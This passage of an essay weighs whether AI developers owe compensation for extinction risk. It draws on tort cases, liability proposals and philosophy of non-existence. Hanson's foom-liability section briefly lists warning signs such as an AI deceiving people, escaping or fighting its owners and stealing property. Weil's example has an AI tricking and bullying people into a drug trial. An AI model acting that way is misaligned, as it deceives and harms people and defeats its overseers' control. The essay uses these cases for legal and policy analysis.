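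Consent is the other gap, and in *Full speed ahead!* Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions it. Häggström's earlier paper begins with a taxi driver offering to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse, but the driver at least asked them. Häggström accepts that AI companies can't give everybody a veto. He thinks they need democratic consent instead, and in his reply to Bostrom he suggests a solid majority of the world's population.

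In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants and lets a planner decide when to operate. Many people want their children to have happy lives, or the world not to end, and a count of their own healthy years misses this. Bostrom replies that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help her make it. He also says he would not defend a view that considers only existing people as the whole truth, and his paper states that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Considering only existing people is less of a problem when compensating people exposed to the risk, because their claims depend only on what they themselves stood to gain or lose, though what they stood to lose includes their children.

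Bostrom's answer is a reasonable defence of his paper, but it doesn't help a developer. A surgeon who cures a woman against her will might owe her little or no money, but she still didn't agree to the operation, just as Goodin, in his example, didn't agree to the sale of his house.

Some people would have refused. Häggström guesses that most would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction for continued AI development. Either answer can be rational. A woman so content that no wealth or medicine could make her life even 1% better should turn down a 1% risk of losing it, while the woman who hopes that AI will cure her terminal illness might accept a 50% risk.

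A single payment based on the average person would pay the dying woman for a gamble she wanted and give the contented woman less than she would have demanded. Asking people afterwards what they would have accepted won't solve this, because everyone would have a reason to name a high price. A court or legislature would probably have to use one figure for everybody and deduct only benefits that nearly everybody had a real chance to enjoy.

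## How courts treat danger without injury, and proposals for AI developers

Survivors who sued an AI developer for endangering them would be making a claim similar to those of workers who breathed asbestos and families who drank polluted water. Such people have sued for decades, often while still healthy. Courts have awarded them little for the danger itself, though some have awarded the cost of precautions it made necessary.

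### Fear, risk and scarred lungs

Michael Buckley was a pipefitter for Metro-North, an American commuter railroad. From 1985 to 1988 he spent about an hour of each working day removing insulation from pipes, often covering himself in asbestos dust. One expert witness estimated his added risk of dying from it at 1% to 5%, and another at 1% to 3%. That is at least as high as the survivors' risk in the opening example, and his employer admitted negligence. Buckley, who had no symptoms, sued for the distress of fearing cancer and for the cost of future checkups. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him on both claims in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997).

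The law on railroad workers allowed damages for distress if the employer's carelessness had caused a physical impact or put the worker at immediate risk of physical harm. The justices held that contact with dust that might cause a disease years later was not a physical impact. People who had won such cases had been through sudden, violent events, such as a car crash, a gas explosion or a near miss by a train. The justices also feared many trivial claims, and liability that nobody could predict or limit. Buckley's distress was hard to prove because he had kept working with insulation when he could have transferred, and had kept smoking against his doctors' advice.

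A survivor could argue that an AI catastrophe might have killed everyone in a day, so the danger was more like a near miss with a train than Buckley's exposure to asbestos dust. But the practical worries would count against her even more than they did against Buckley. Eight billion people could bring the same claim, and most of them, however frightened, carried on much as before.

Some British workers had more physical evidence of their exposure than Buckley did. Asbestos had left pleural plaques on their lungs, patches of thickened tissue that hardly ever cause symptoms. Courts had awarded damages for plaques since about 1985, according to Holland (2005), the trial judge in *Grieves v F.T. Everard & Sons*. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously ended these awards in a group of test cases known as *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating*.

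The workers had argued that even if the plaques were not an injury on their own, they were enough when combined with the risk of a fatal disease and the anxiety about it. *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited*, a guide to the cases by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that the judges replied that nothing added to nothing is still nothing. The plaques were only a sign that a worker had breathed in the dust that might cause the later diseases, and did not cause those diseases themselves.

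One of the workers, Mr Grieves, had developed a psychiatric illness from worrying, and he lost too. Thompsons' *House of Lords rejects pleural plaques claim* gives two reasons: that the risk would not have made a person of reasonable fortitude ill, and that his illness came from worry about a disease he didn't have. Someone who broke down from dread of an AI catastrophe would have to overcome both objections. The British Asbestos Newsletter (2007), a campaigning publication, estimated that the ruling cost sufferers up to £25 million a year. The Scottish Parliament reversed it for Scotland in 2009, but only for people whose lungs showed plaques or similar changes, so workers who had breathed the same dust but had clear scans still got nothing.

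The most recent of these rulings concerns credit reports. TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, put alerts on the files of people whose names matched those of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers on a government list. According to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*, 8,185 people sued together, but TransUnion had sent misleading reports to third parties about only 1,853 of them. For the other 6,332, the danger posed by the alert never materialized. A jury awarded the whole group $60 million, later cut to $40 million, and the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. The National Law Review (2021) quotes the majority's rule as "No concrete harm, no standing", where standing means the right to bring a case in a federal court.

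In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the majority imagined a woman driving home just ahead of a reckless driver swerving across lanes. If she gets home safely, they thought, she has reason to celebrate and no reason to sue. People who survive an AI extinction risk that never materializes would be in nearly the same position. The majority accepted that someone in imminent danger can ask a court to stop it, and left open whether distress at learning of a risk might be concrete enough for damages. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* describes a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas, who thought that even the people whose credit reports were never sent to third parties had suffered harm.

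Spending money to avoid a danger may not help a claimant either. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the same court had held that people can't gain standing by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't "certainly impending". That rule would make it hard for the man who put his savings into a shelter to establish standing.

### When courts pay for precautions

The residents of Jackson Township, New Jersey, did better. Chemicals from the town's landfill had leaked into their wells, and some residents had drunk the water for up to six years. Investigators identified twelve chemicals, four of them known to cause cancer. A jury awarded 339 residents about $15.9 million, including $5.4 million for twenty months without running water, $2.1 million for distress, and $8.2 million for yearly medical checks to catch disease early.

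In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), Justice Stein of the state's supreme court upheld the $5.4 million because the residents had suffered a definite, everyday loss. For nearly two years they had hauled their water home in containers or out of barrels that weighed more than 100 pounds. The court rejected the award for distress because state law protects public bodies from most claims for pain and suffering. But it restored the money for medical checks, which an appeal court had taken away. According to Szaferman's *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, a summary by the residents' lawyers, this was the first time New Jersey had recognized a right to such damages.

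The court refused to award damages for the extra risk of cancer. Harden (1989), in *Remedies*, points out that the risk was "unquantified", but a survivor with a good estimate might not do better. Buckley had figures from two experts and still didn't get damages for distress.

Courts can award the cost of checkups more easily than damages for risk because the judge has to decide only whether a sensible doctor would order the tests and what they cost, not whether danger is a loss. American courts still disagree about these awards. In Buckley's case, seven justices rejected a right to a lump sum for future checkups, while the other two would have let him claim the cost. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Norfolk v. Ayers*, a brief in a later asbestos case, lists a 2001 Alabama decision that followed the majority. The New Jersey court itself wanted future awards to go into a fund, supervised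 by a judge, that would pay for tests as people had them.

None of this does much for someone who has outlived an extinction risk. A resident of Jackson Township might have had an undetected tumour, but once an AI system is safe, there is nothing to look for in the survivors' bodies. The nearest equivalent would be for a court to make the developer pay independent experts to monitor the system while it was still dangerous. That money could be very well spent, but none of it would go to the people at risk.

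### Whether the rule should change

Adar and Perry begin their case for reform with Buckley. They point out that under present negligence law, he couldn't even have obtained a court order to stop the exposure while it was happening.

They make three arguments. The first is that negligence law is inconsistent, because people owe each other reasonable care and carelessness breaches that duty, yet courts ignore the breach unless someone gets hurt. The second is that the rule is unfair to the person in danger, who can only hope, while the person who put her there is not even reprimanded. The third is that if the law is supposed to make people careful, courts don't need to wait for an accident and then use the damages to warn everyone else.

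The argument about incentives is especially strong for extinction, because no trial could be held afterward. Adar and Perry also dislike how lawyers now get around the requirement of harm, by presenting a risk as distress or as a special kind of harm. They would rather drop the requirement openly. That would help the survivors, who can more easily show that they were wronged than that they were harmed.

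In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Scheuerman argues against awarding damages for risk alone. She argues that a risk is only an estimate of whether something bad may happen, so a person who bears one has not yet lost anything. She also finds no support for such damages in the usual purposes of private law, such as deterring carelessness, compensating victims or doing justice between two people.

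Scheuerman's main example is a scare about Toyotas suddenly accelerating out of control. Owners filed more than 200 lawsuits, many of them over cars that had never done so. US regulators received 3,054 complaints between January 2000 and March 2010, and 43% of them arrived in the last two months of that period, when the story was getting heavy news coverage. Investigators could trace only six to a fault in the vehicle, and concluded that drivers had most often pressed the wrong pedal. Scheuerman doesn't want real dangers to go unpunished, and she notes that regulators can often act without proving that anyone got hurt.

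This argument is persuasive for cars, because an owner whose Toyota does accelerate out of control can sue afterwards, or her family can, so little is lost by making her wait. If an extinction risk materializes, nobody will be left to sue. The Toyota scare is still a useful warning, because a jury sitting soon after an alarming AI story might award damages for the alarm rather than the risk. Leaving the matter to regulators would avoid that problem, and a large enough fine might make developers careful, but the money would go to the government, not to the people put at risk.

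### Companies that cannot pay

Most writers on AI liability care more about preventing a catastrophe than about paying survivors. They start from the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a company can't pay the full damages it owes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) illustrates the scale of such damages with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

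A company worth $200 billion loses everything if it causes a $200 billion accident, and it loses no more if the accident does $20 trillion in damage. The law therefore gives it no financial reason to spend anything on keeping the damage from growing beyond $200 billion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the same point in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too big for compensation to be feasible.

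Five proposals try to overcome this obstacle. The main questions for survivors are who would receive the money and what would have to happen before anyone was paid.

| Proposal | Who gets the money | What has to happen first | Does it compensate the exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalypse insurance | Everyone at risk | Nothing | Yes |
| Foom liability | People hurt in a smaller accident, and some wider group | A near miss | Slightly, at most |
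| Punitive damages for uninsurable risk | People hurt in a smaller accident | A near miss | No |
| Shared residual liability | Victims of a catastrophe | A catastrophe that leaves courts and companies standing | No |
| State risk premiums | Safety research | Nothing | No |

### Paying everyone in advance

Under apocalypse insurance, which is a direct payment rather than an insurance policy, a developer would pay every person it put at risk before anything happened, and would pay more the more recklessly it behaved. Supporters think that a company that risks other people's lives and can't cover the loss is in effect stealing from them. Of the five proposals, only this one would pay the girl in Azerbaijan for the danger she was in.

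They don't expect any government to adopt it, and they give few details. One difficulty is that there is no agreed probability of extinction. Forecasters with good track records have put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If the world is worth 20 years of its economic output, the expected loss is about $100 billion a year until the end of the century, or roughly $12 per person per year. But this values each person at about $250,000. At $10 million each, the loss would be 40 times larger, and a 10% risk would multiply it by another 26. Supporters suggest taking the probability from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but nobody who correctly bet on extinction could collect.

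Another objection is that some people would accept no price. One critic of the scheme would take a 16% chance of death for a million dollars now, but wouldn't take it for any sum if he already had $50 million. If everyone had to agree, one such person could stop the project, which some supporters might welcome. If not everyone had to agree, an official would have to set the premium, and the payment would still be compensation but no longer a trade between willing parties.

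The strongest objection to apocalypse insurance concerns how developers could pay for it. Supporters would let them use some of the value their technology creates. Suppose a company plans to keep 10% of everything a superintelligence produces and give humanity the other 90%. It could pay its premium on paper by offering 91% instead, since the extra 1% would be worth far more than $100 billion a year. The company would only have changed a promise about the future, and would be no less dangerous.

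Bostrom and colleagues recommended that the people at risk should share in the gains, so a share of the future must have some value as compensation. But the company can promise it without paying anything now. Supporters of the scheme see part of this problem, and suggest that a developer might borrow only against gains that a slightly later and safer rival would not have produced. Lawmakers could also require some cash. But a cash premium might stop a project with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of a wonderful future, and many people would be sorry to lose that future.

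### Paying people hurt in near misses

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson seeks a policy that would work whether the danger is large or small. The danger is "foom", a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasons that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, in which a system tries to hide its plans and fails, or breaks free but can't do much damage. If near misses are expensive enough, he argues, developers will work hard to avoid them, and much of that work will also prevent the worst case.

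He would make developers liable for certain harms even when they had been careful, as the law already does with people who keep tigers or use dynamite, and would require them to carry insurance. The damages would be

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed amount above zero, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had owners who monitored it carelessly, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, and stole other people's property.

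Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2, and a system does $1 million of harm. The developer owes $2 million with none of the warning signs, $16 million with three, and $512 million with all eight. Unlike apocalypse insurance, this formula doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of extinction. That is an advantage, but it also means the total doesn't put a dollar value on the danger to everyone else.

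In 2024 Hanson added that the victims should receive not much more than their damages, with the rest going to a "much more diffuse recipient". If that recipient were the whole human race, everyone exposed to the risk would receive something, but the remaining $511 million would come to about six cents per person.

Weil's proposal ties the payment to the size of the risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it tricks and bullies people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to get what it wants, and luckily it has done so on a small scale. Weil would have the jury add punitive damages for the much worse things it might have done. Each victim's share would be

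*S* = *U* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*U* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the victim's own damages, and *C*ₜ is the total ordinary damage the system could be expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely the victim's injury is connected with the larger danger. If precautions that halved the risk of her injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. If they would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of *E*ₚ over all ordinary injuries.

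Suppose the system had a one in a million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so *U* is $80 billion. A patient with $1 million of injuries, out of an expected total of $100 million, would get 1% of *U*, or $800 million. If her injury was half as closely connected to the extinction risk as the average injury, she would get $400 million. The jury would have to estimate *U* from what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system, and ignore anything discovered later.

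This is an ingenious way to make developers careful, since a company that expects to pay for the whole risk has a reason to reduce all of it. But it makes little sense as compensation for danger, because the patient collects hundreds of millions of dollars for a risk while the eight billion other people who faced it get nothing.

Weil's proposal also depends on near misses happening. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. Developers might even learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large danger. The last fraction in the formula is meant to discourage this, because precautions that reduce only ordinary injuries leave the punitive damages as high as before. But a company that prevented every ordinary injury would owe no punitive damages. In the opening example, the danger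 passed without injuring anyone, so the company would have owed nothing under either Hanson's formula or Weil's.

For a 1 in 100 risk, *U* is $800 trillion, and the company is again judgment-proof. Weil would therefore also require insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities, according to a notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk he gave there. A reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests $10 billion to $100 billion of cover for the most ambitious labs. That would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to run another month of tests, but it is a tiny part of $800 trillion. Requiring cover for the full amount would stop the project, because no insurer could provide it.

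### Payments through the industry or the state

Friedman proposes that if one AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, all the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. A formula would use measures such as computing power and AI revenue as proxies for risk. Friedman expects rivals to start monitoring each other and sharing safety tools, since any of them could have to pay for another's mistake.

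A company might take more risks if its competitors will pay part of the damages. Friedman's simplest answer is that competitors should pay nothing until the company at fault has exhausted its own assets. The scheme would help the victims of a large but limited disaster, but not people who were endangered and unhurt. The judgment-proof problem would also remain for the industry as a whole, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt every company in it.

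American nuclear power already works in a similar way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The paper proposes comparable layers for AI. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that lawmakers should push the largest developers into a specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. It would cover the catastrophes ordinary policies leave out, and would have good reason to inspect its members. All these arrangements pay after an accident, so their value against extinction depends on the inspections.

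*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes something closer to what the survivors need, because developers would pay before anything goes wrong. The government would act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. The paper recommends this over Weil's punitive damages, partly because injuries reliably connected with extinction may be hard to find. The fees would go back to the industry for safety research, under a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers over those with one rich backer.

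The developers thus pay for the danger, and the money returns to their own industry. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because if the research works, the girl in Azerbaijan is less likely to die, and she might well prefer that to a cheque. But the research does not make up for the danger she has already faced, and once the risk is over, there is no danger left for it to remove.

### What a new law could do

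No 2026 bill or lawsuit appears to offer anyone damages just for having lived through a catastrophic AI risk. Weil's framework was still a proposal in February 2026, though according to the Harvard notice he regularly advises legislators.

A federal law giving survivors the right to sue might not be enough, because federal courts could still turn them away. In her dissent in the *TransUnion* case, Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court had for the first time turned away a group of people whom Congress had specifically allowed to sue, Bloomberg Law reports. State courts don't have to follow the rule the Court applied in that case, so a state law might work better.

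A legislature could also bypass the courts by charging developers for the risk, as the 2024 paper suggests, and dividing the money among the people who bore it, as apocalypse insurance would. Nobody would have to prove an injury or hire a lawyer to recover a few dollars. But the legislature of the country where the developer pays taxes would probably pay its own citizens before people who can't vote there, such as the girl in Azerbaijan.

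## Why people born later seem to have no claim

Suppose a legislature made AI developers pay for a 1% risk of extinction and divided the money among the people who had borne that risk. A boy who was conceived before the project began, and who was six when the danger ended, gets $100,000. His sister, conceived a year later, gets nothing. When she is older, she objects that she had more at stake than he did, because extinction would have taken only the rest of his life but could have prevented all of hers.

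### The zero-loss argument

The case against her takes four steps:

1. The compensation a developer owes someone for a pure risk is *pL*, the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by what she would lose in it.
2. The bad outcome was extinction, and if it had happened, the sister would never have existed.
3. Someone who never exists loses nothing, so *L* = 0.
4. The developer therefore owes her *p* × 0 = 0, however large *p* was.

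A higher risk would increase her brother's payment, but she would still get nothing. This is true even if the developer pays only on survival, because her payment would then be *pL* divided by 1 − *p*, and her *pL* is zero.

She could dispute the formula, but her brother's claim depends on it too. She also can't deny that extinction would have prevented her from existing. If AI had instead killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would still have had children, perhaps in a poorer and more frightening world, and those children could have lost something. A company that risked a smaller disaster might therefore owe something to people born later, while a company that risked extinction owes them nothing. This odd result casts some doubt on the premise that someone who never exists loses nothing.

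### How the non-identity problem differs

The zero-loss argument is easy to confuse with the non-identity problem because both depend on somebody not existing. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, explains the latter with two women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die at forty instead of eighty unless she takes a painless treatment. Refusing would make things much worse for that child. Clare isn't pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will have a child who lives to eighty.

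Most people think Clare should wait two months before conceiving. Yet if she doesn't, the child she has can't complain that waiting would have been better for him, because she would then have conceived somebody else. Waiting would be better for "her child" only if that phrase means whichever child she ends up having, rather than one particular person.

Parfit gives a larger example. A community chooses a cheap energy policy that worsens global warming, and centuries later floods and heat waves kill many people. But those people would never have existed under the better policy, so if their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for them. Parfit thinks the choice was just as wrong as if it had been worse for them. Other philosophers think it was wrong, but less so. David Boonin holds that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for nobody, though Parfit reports that Boonin finds this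 troubling when an energy policy's toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people five hundred years later.

Even if Parfit is right, the wrong may not give anybody a claim. He compares Clare with Sarah, whose children would all die at forty, whenever she conceived them. Most people think Sarah may have a child and would not violate the child's rights by doing so. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. If Clare still acts wrongly, it must be because she could easily have had a different child, who would have lived to eighty. So Clare's actual child seems to have no claim against her, even if she should have waited.

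In *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, McMahan suggests that an act that causes a child to exist with a harmful condition may be bad for the child, and so harm him, without being worse for him than the alternative. A child born with a painful disease might therefore have a complaint, but this reasoning doesn't help a healthy girl born into a world that came through the danger safely, because the danger left nothing bad in her life.

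The sister is in much the same position as Clare's child. Suppose her parents planned to have a second child when their son was three, but news about AI frightened them, so they waited until researchers had made the systems safe. Without the company's risky project, they would have had a different child years earlier. The sister can't complain that the project frightened her parents, because she would never have been born otherwise.

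Nearly everyone born after a major technological change similarly would not have been born without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Parfit asking how many people could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars.

The non-identity problem and the zero-loss argument both involve comparing the sister's life with an alternative in which she doesn't exist, but the alternatives differ. In the non-identity problem, the company is careful and her parents have another child instead of her. In the zero-loss argument, the company's gamble fails and no one is left to have children.

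### Three claimants

A person could face only one of these obstacles. Suppose that before the project begins, a couple leave one egg and one sperm cell frozen at a clinic, with instructions to combine them on a fixed date twenty years later. By that date the danger has passed. If the clinic follows its instructions, the same girl will be born whatever AI companies do, as long as they don't kill everybody.

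| | Would this person exist if the company had been careful? | What would this person lose in an extinction? | What does the zero-loss argument say the company owes for a 1% risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brother | Yes | The rest of his life | $100,000 |
| The sister | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| The girl from the clinic | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |

The non-identity problem doesn't apply to the girl from the clinic, because she can compare her life with the one she would have led if the company had been careful. But the comparison doesn't help her much, because everyone survived and the two lives are probably about equally good. Her actual life may even be better if AI has produced new medicines. Her only possible complaint is that the company lowered her chance of being born from 100% to 99%. Whether that harmed her depends on whether never being born would have been a loss.

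The sister might make the same complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that some philosophers think many non-identity arguments involve a mistake about probability. When the project began, nobody could have predicted the sister's conception, and a reckless company was no more likely than a careful one to lead to her birth, even though in hindsight she seems to have needed the risky project in order to exist. On this view, the risk of extinction slightly lowered her chance of existing, just as it did for the girl from the clinic.

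A person born later had only a tiny chance of being born to begin with. Suppose that, extinction aside, her chance was one in a trillion whether or not the company was careful. A 1% risk of extinction lowered that chance by one in a hundred trillion. Even if a whole life is worth $20 million, her loss was worth less than a millionth of a dollar. She can't object to using these odds, because anyone who claims compensation for a pure risk relies on the chances as they stood beforehand.

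### Whether never existing is a loss

The girl from the clinic still has a claim if never existing would have been a loss to her. The philosopher John Broome argues that it could not have been, in a passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) quote in full in *The Value of Existence*. If it is better for her to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". So it can't be better for her to live than never to have lived.

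If he is right, extinction would not have made her worse off, and the company owes her nothing. Strictly, though, *L* is undefined rather than zero. A loss is normally the difference between two levels of well-being, and Bykvist (2007) points out that someone who does not exist is not well off to any degree, "not even to a zero degree". The subtraction therefore can't be done.

Giving non-existence a well-being score of 0 would help her claim. If her life scores 80, extinction would have left her 80 points worse off. The philosopher Melinda Roberts once defended this scoring. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that it makes no sense to give a level of well-being to somebody who doesn't exist.

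They have their own reason to resist Broome's conclusion. Suppose people alive today can choose between two futures without making themselves worse off. In one, everybody born later has an excellent life. In the other, the same number of different people have hellish lives. The first future is clearly better. But if existence can't be better or worse for anyone than non-existence, the first future isn't better for anybody. Anyone who thinks an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone would then have to say that neither future is better.

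Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think Broome's argument goes wrong in its second step. The claim that living is better for the girl than never living relates three things, the girl and two possible states of the world. The states can be compared even if only one of them comes about, but she has to exist. She does exist, so living can be better for her. If she had never existed, it would not have been true that her non-existence was worse for her, because there would have been no girl for the relation to include. They suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about her and so would prefer a world in which she has a good life to one in which she never exists. On their view, that preference is enough to make living better for her.

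Her claim depends on what counts as a loss. If a loss is measured by how much worse off she would have been in an extinction, she still has none, because she would not have been worse off. But she can truthfully say today that never existing is worse for her than the life she has, and she might argue that this comparison is what matters. She would then need to put a figure on the difference. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz don't base the comparison on two levels of well-being, so their account doesn't supply a figure, and the sum the company owes her is undefined.

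Parfit takes a position between theirs and Broome's. He thinks existing can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. Having friends, for example, is good in itself, not just because having none would be worse. He supports this with the case of Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. The life of suffering would plainly be bad for Sam, even though Sam would not exist to benefit from avoiding it. Parfit argues that if a terrible life can be bad for someone in this way, a happy life can be good for someone in the same way.

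On Parfit's view, the girl from the clinic has received a benefit. But if she had never existed, nobody would have missed out on it, so she was never at risk of a loss and the company owes her nothing. He adds that people with good lives have reason to be grateful to those who caused them to exist. It would be strange for the sister to feel grateful to a reckless AI company, but it would be even harder for her to explain how its recklessness had harmed her.

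Only one of the replies to Broome would clearly give the girl money. In *On the social and personal value of existence*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) argue that never existing can be worse for someone who never exists. They imagine the children Admiral Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had not died at Trafalgar. People can describe such a child and his life, and if that life would have been great, they can say that it was worse for him not to be born. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that the child has no level of well-being, but they think it is enough that some level of well-being in life is just as good for a person as never existing. Any life above that level is then better for that person than never existing.

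Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also object to the guardian angel test. Suppose that a couple are considering having a child who would suffer terribly. On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view, never existing is better for the child, because his guardian angel would prefer it. But once the couple have irrevocably decided against having him, there will never be a child, and on the same view never existing is no longer better for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve find this change very peculiar. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have since reworded the test to refer to what the angel would prefer instead of what she would choose, because they thought the earlier wording invited a misreading.

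If Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are right, the girl from the clinic would have lost the whole value of her life to extinction. The $10 million in the earlier examples was for an average American with about 40 years left. At the same rate, a life of 80 years is worth about $20 million, so she would get $200,000 for a 1% risk. That is twice as much as an average adult who had actually been in danger would get.

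| | Would extinction have been worse for the girl from the clinic? | What the company owes her for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | No | Nothing |
| Parfit | No, although her life is good for her | Nothing |
| Arrhenius and Rabinowicz | No, although never existing is worse for her than the life she has | Undefined |
| Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve | Yes | About $200,000 |

These philosophers are discussing the value of existence, and they did not propose any of these sums. The $200,000 shows how strange the results would be if a view about value were turned directly into a rule about compensation. Suppose the sister's mother had spent a year unsure whether to have a second child, with a 50% chance of deciding against it. By the same reasoning, she exposed her daughter to a 50% risk of losing $20 million and owes her $10 million. A friend who advised the mother to stop at one child might also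 owe the daughter compensation.

The mother was surely entitled to decide whether the girl would exist, and the company wasn't. But if that is the difference between them, the size of the loss can't settle whether the girl has a claim. She also has to show that the company had a duty to her not to prevent her existence. Broome reports Jan Narveson's argument that nobody can owe a person a duty to bring her into existence, because anyone who broke that duty would not be failing anybody. The same seems true of a duty not to prevent someone's existence. If the company had broken that duty by causing extinction, the girl would never have existed to be let down.

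### Losses that may not count

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), Roberts now offers a different way to reach the same conclusion. She accepts that never existing can be a loss, but denies that this loss matters morally. Under her loss distinction thesis, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. So the loss to a child who is hit by a car counts, while the loss to a child who would have been happy but is never conceived doesn't.

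In one of her examples, she is holding a bobcat kitten and fails to save it from something horrible. She could not make up for this by bringing another happy kitten, or even twenty, into existence. But it seems she could if the losses of kittens that never exist counted as much as the losses of those that do. Similarly, she thinks parents should make things better for the children they have, but were never obliged to have them.

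On this view, the girl from the clinic would get nothing even if she could show that never existing would have cost her $20 million. She would have suffered that loss only in a world where she never existed, so it gives her no complaint. This objection doesn't apply to the boy who was alive during the danger, because he would have existed in the world where extinction killed him.

As Roberts presents it, Jeff McMahan's main objection to views of this kind is that they treat happy and miserable children differently. Most people think that the suffering a child would have is a reason not to create him. By the same reasoning, the happiness a child would have should be a reason to create her. Roberts replies that the miserable child suffers in a world where he exists, whereas the happy child misses out only in a world where she doesn't exist.

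McMahan also imagines a chance to settle a distant planet, where many people would have good lives and a smaller number would have terrible ones. If the suffering counts against settling the planet but the happiness doesn't count in favor, settling it seems wrong, and that conclusion is hard to believe. Roberts agrees that settling it would be permissible, but gives another explanation. Each possible settler would have a very good chance of a happy life and a small chance of a miserable one, which is a gamble worth taking for that person. Parents may take a similar gamble for a child who already exists. This explanation doesn't require one settler's happiness to offset another's misery.

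This reply works better for the decision to settle than for its results. Roberts accepts that the world with the settlers would be worse than the one without them, because some of them would be miserable. People who think a planet of mostly happy people is good may find this unacceptable. But rejecting her thesis also has consequences that are hard to accept. She quotes a dilemma McMahan himself describes: if there is only a weak reason to create happy people, the reason to avoid extinction is also weaker than many believe, and if the reason is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

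### Why extinction might still be terrible

Even if people born later have no claim, extinction could still be worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that many people think it would be terrible for a further reason. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, but others will outlive them, whereas extinction would leave no one.

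Parfit isolates this difference with a case in which nobody dies violently. Everyone discovers a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children, and they all choose it. When they die, human history ends. Nobody is worse off, yet Parfit thinks this would probably be "very much worse" than if humanity had continued. He explains this with the Wide Principle, under which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even when the people are different. The long lives would benefit those who had them, but much less than humanity's survival would benefit the vast number of people who could have lived later. He concludes that it would be wrong to increase the risk of extinction.

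Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a narrower conclusion. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilization.
- It would cause existing people to suffer pain or death.
- It would involve various psychological traumas.

Like Kumar, she judges them as a contractualist, for whom an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that, on this view, only the pain or death and the psychological traumas count. Both would happen to people who exist. They are enough to condemn a company that risks eight billion lives, but only the people exposed to that risk have a complaint. If nothing else counts, Parfit's last generation may do nothing wrong, as long as nobody suffers from knowing that they are the last.

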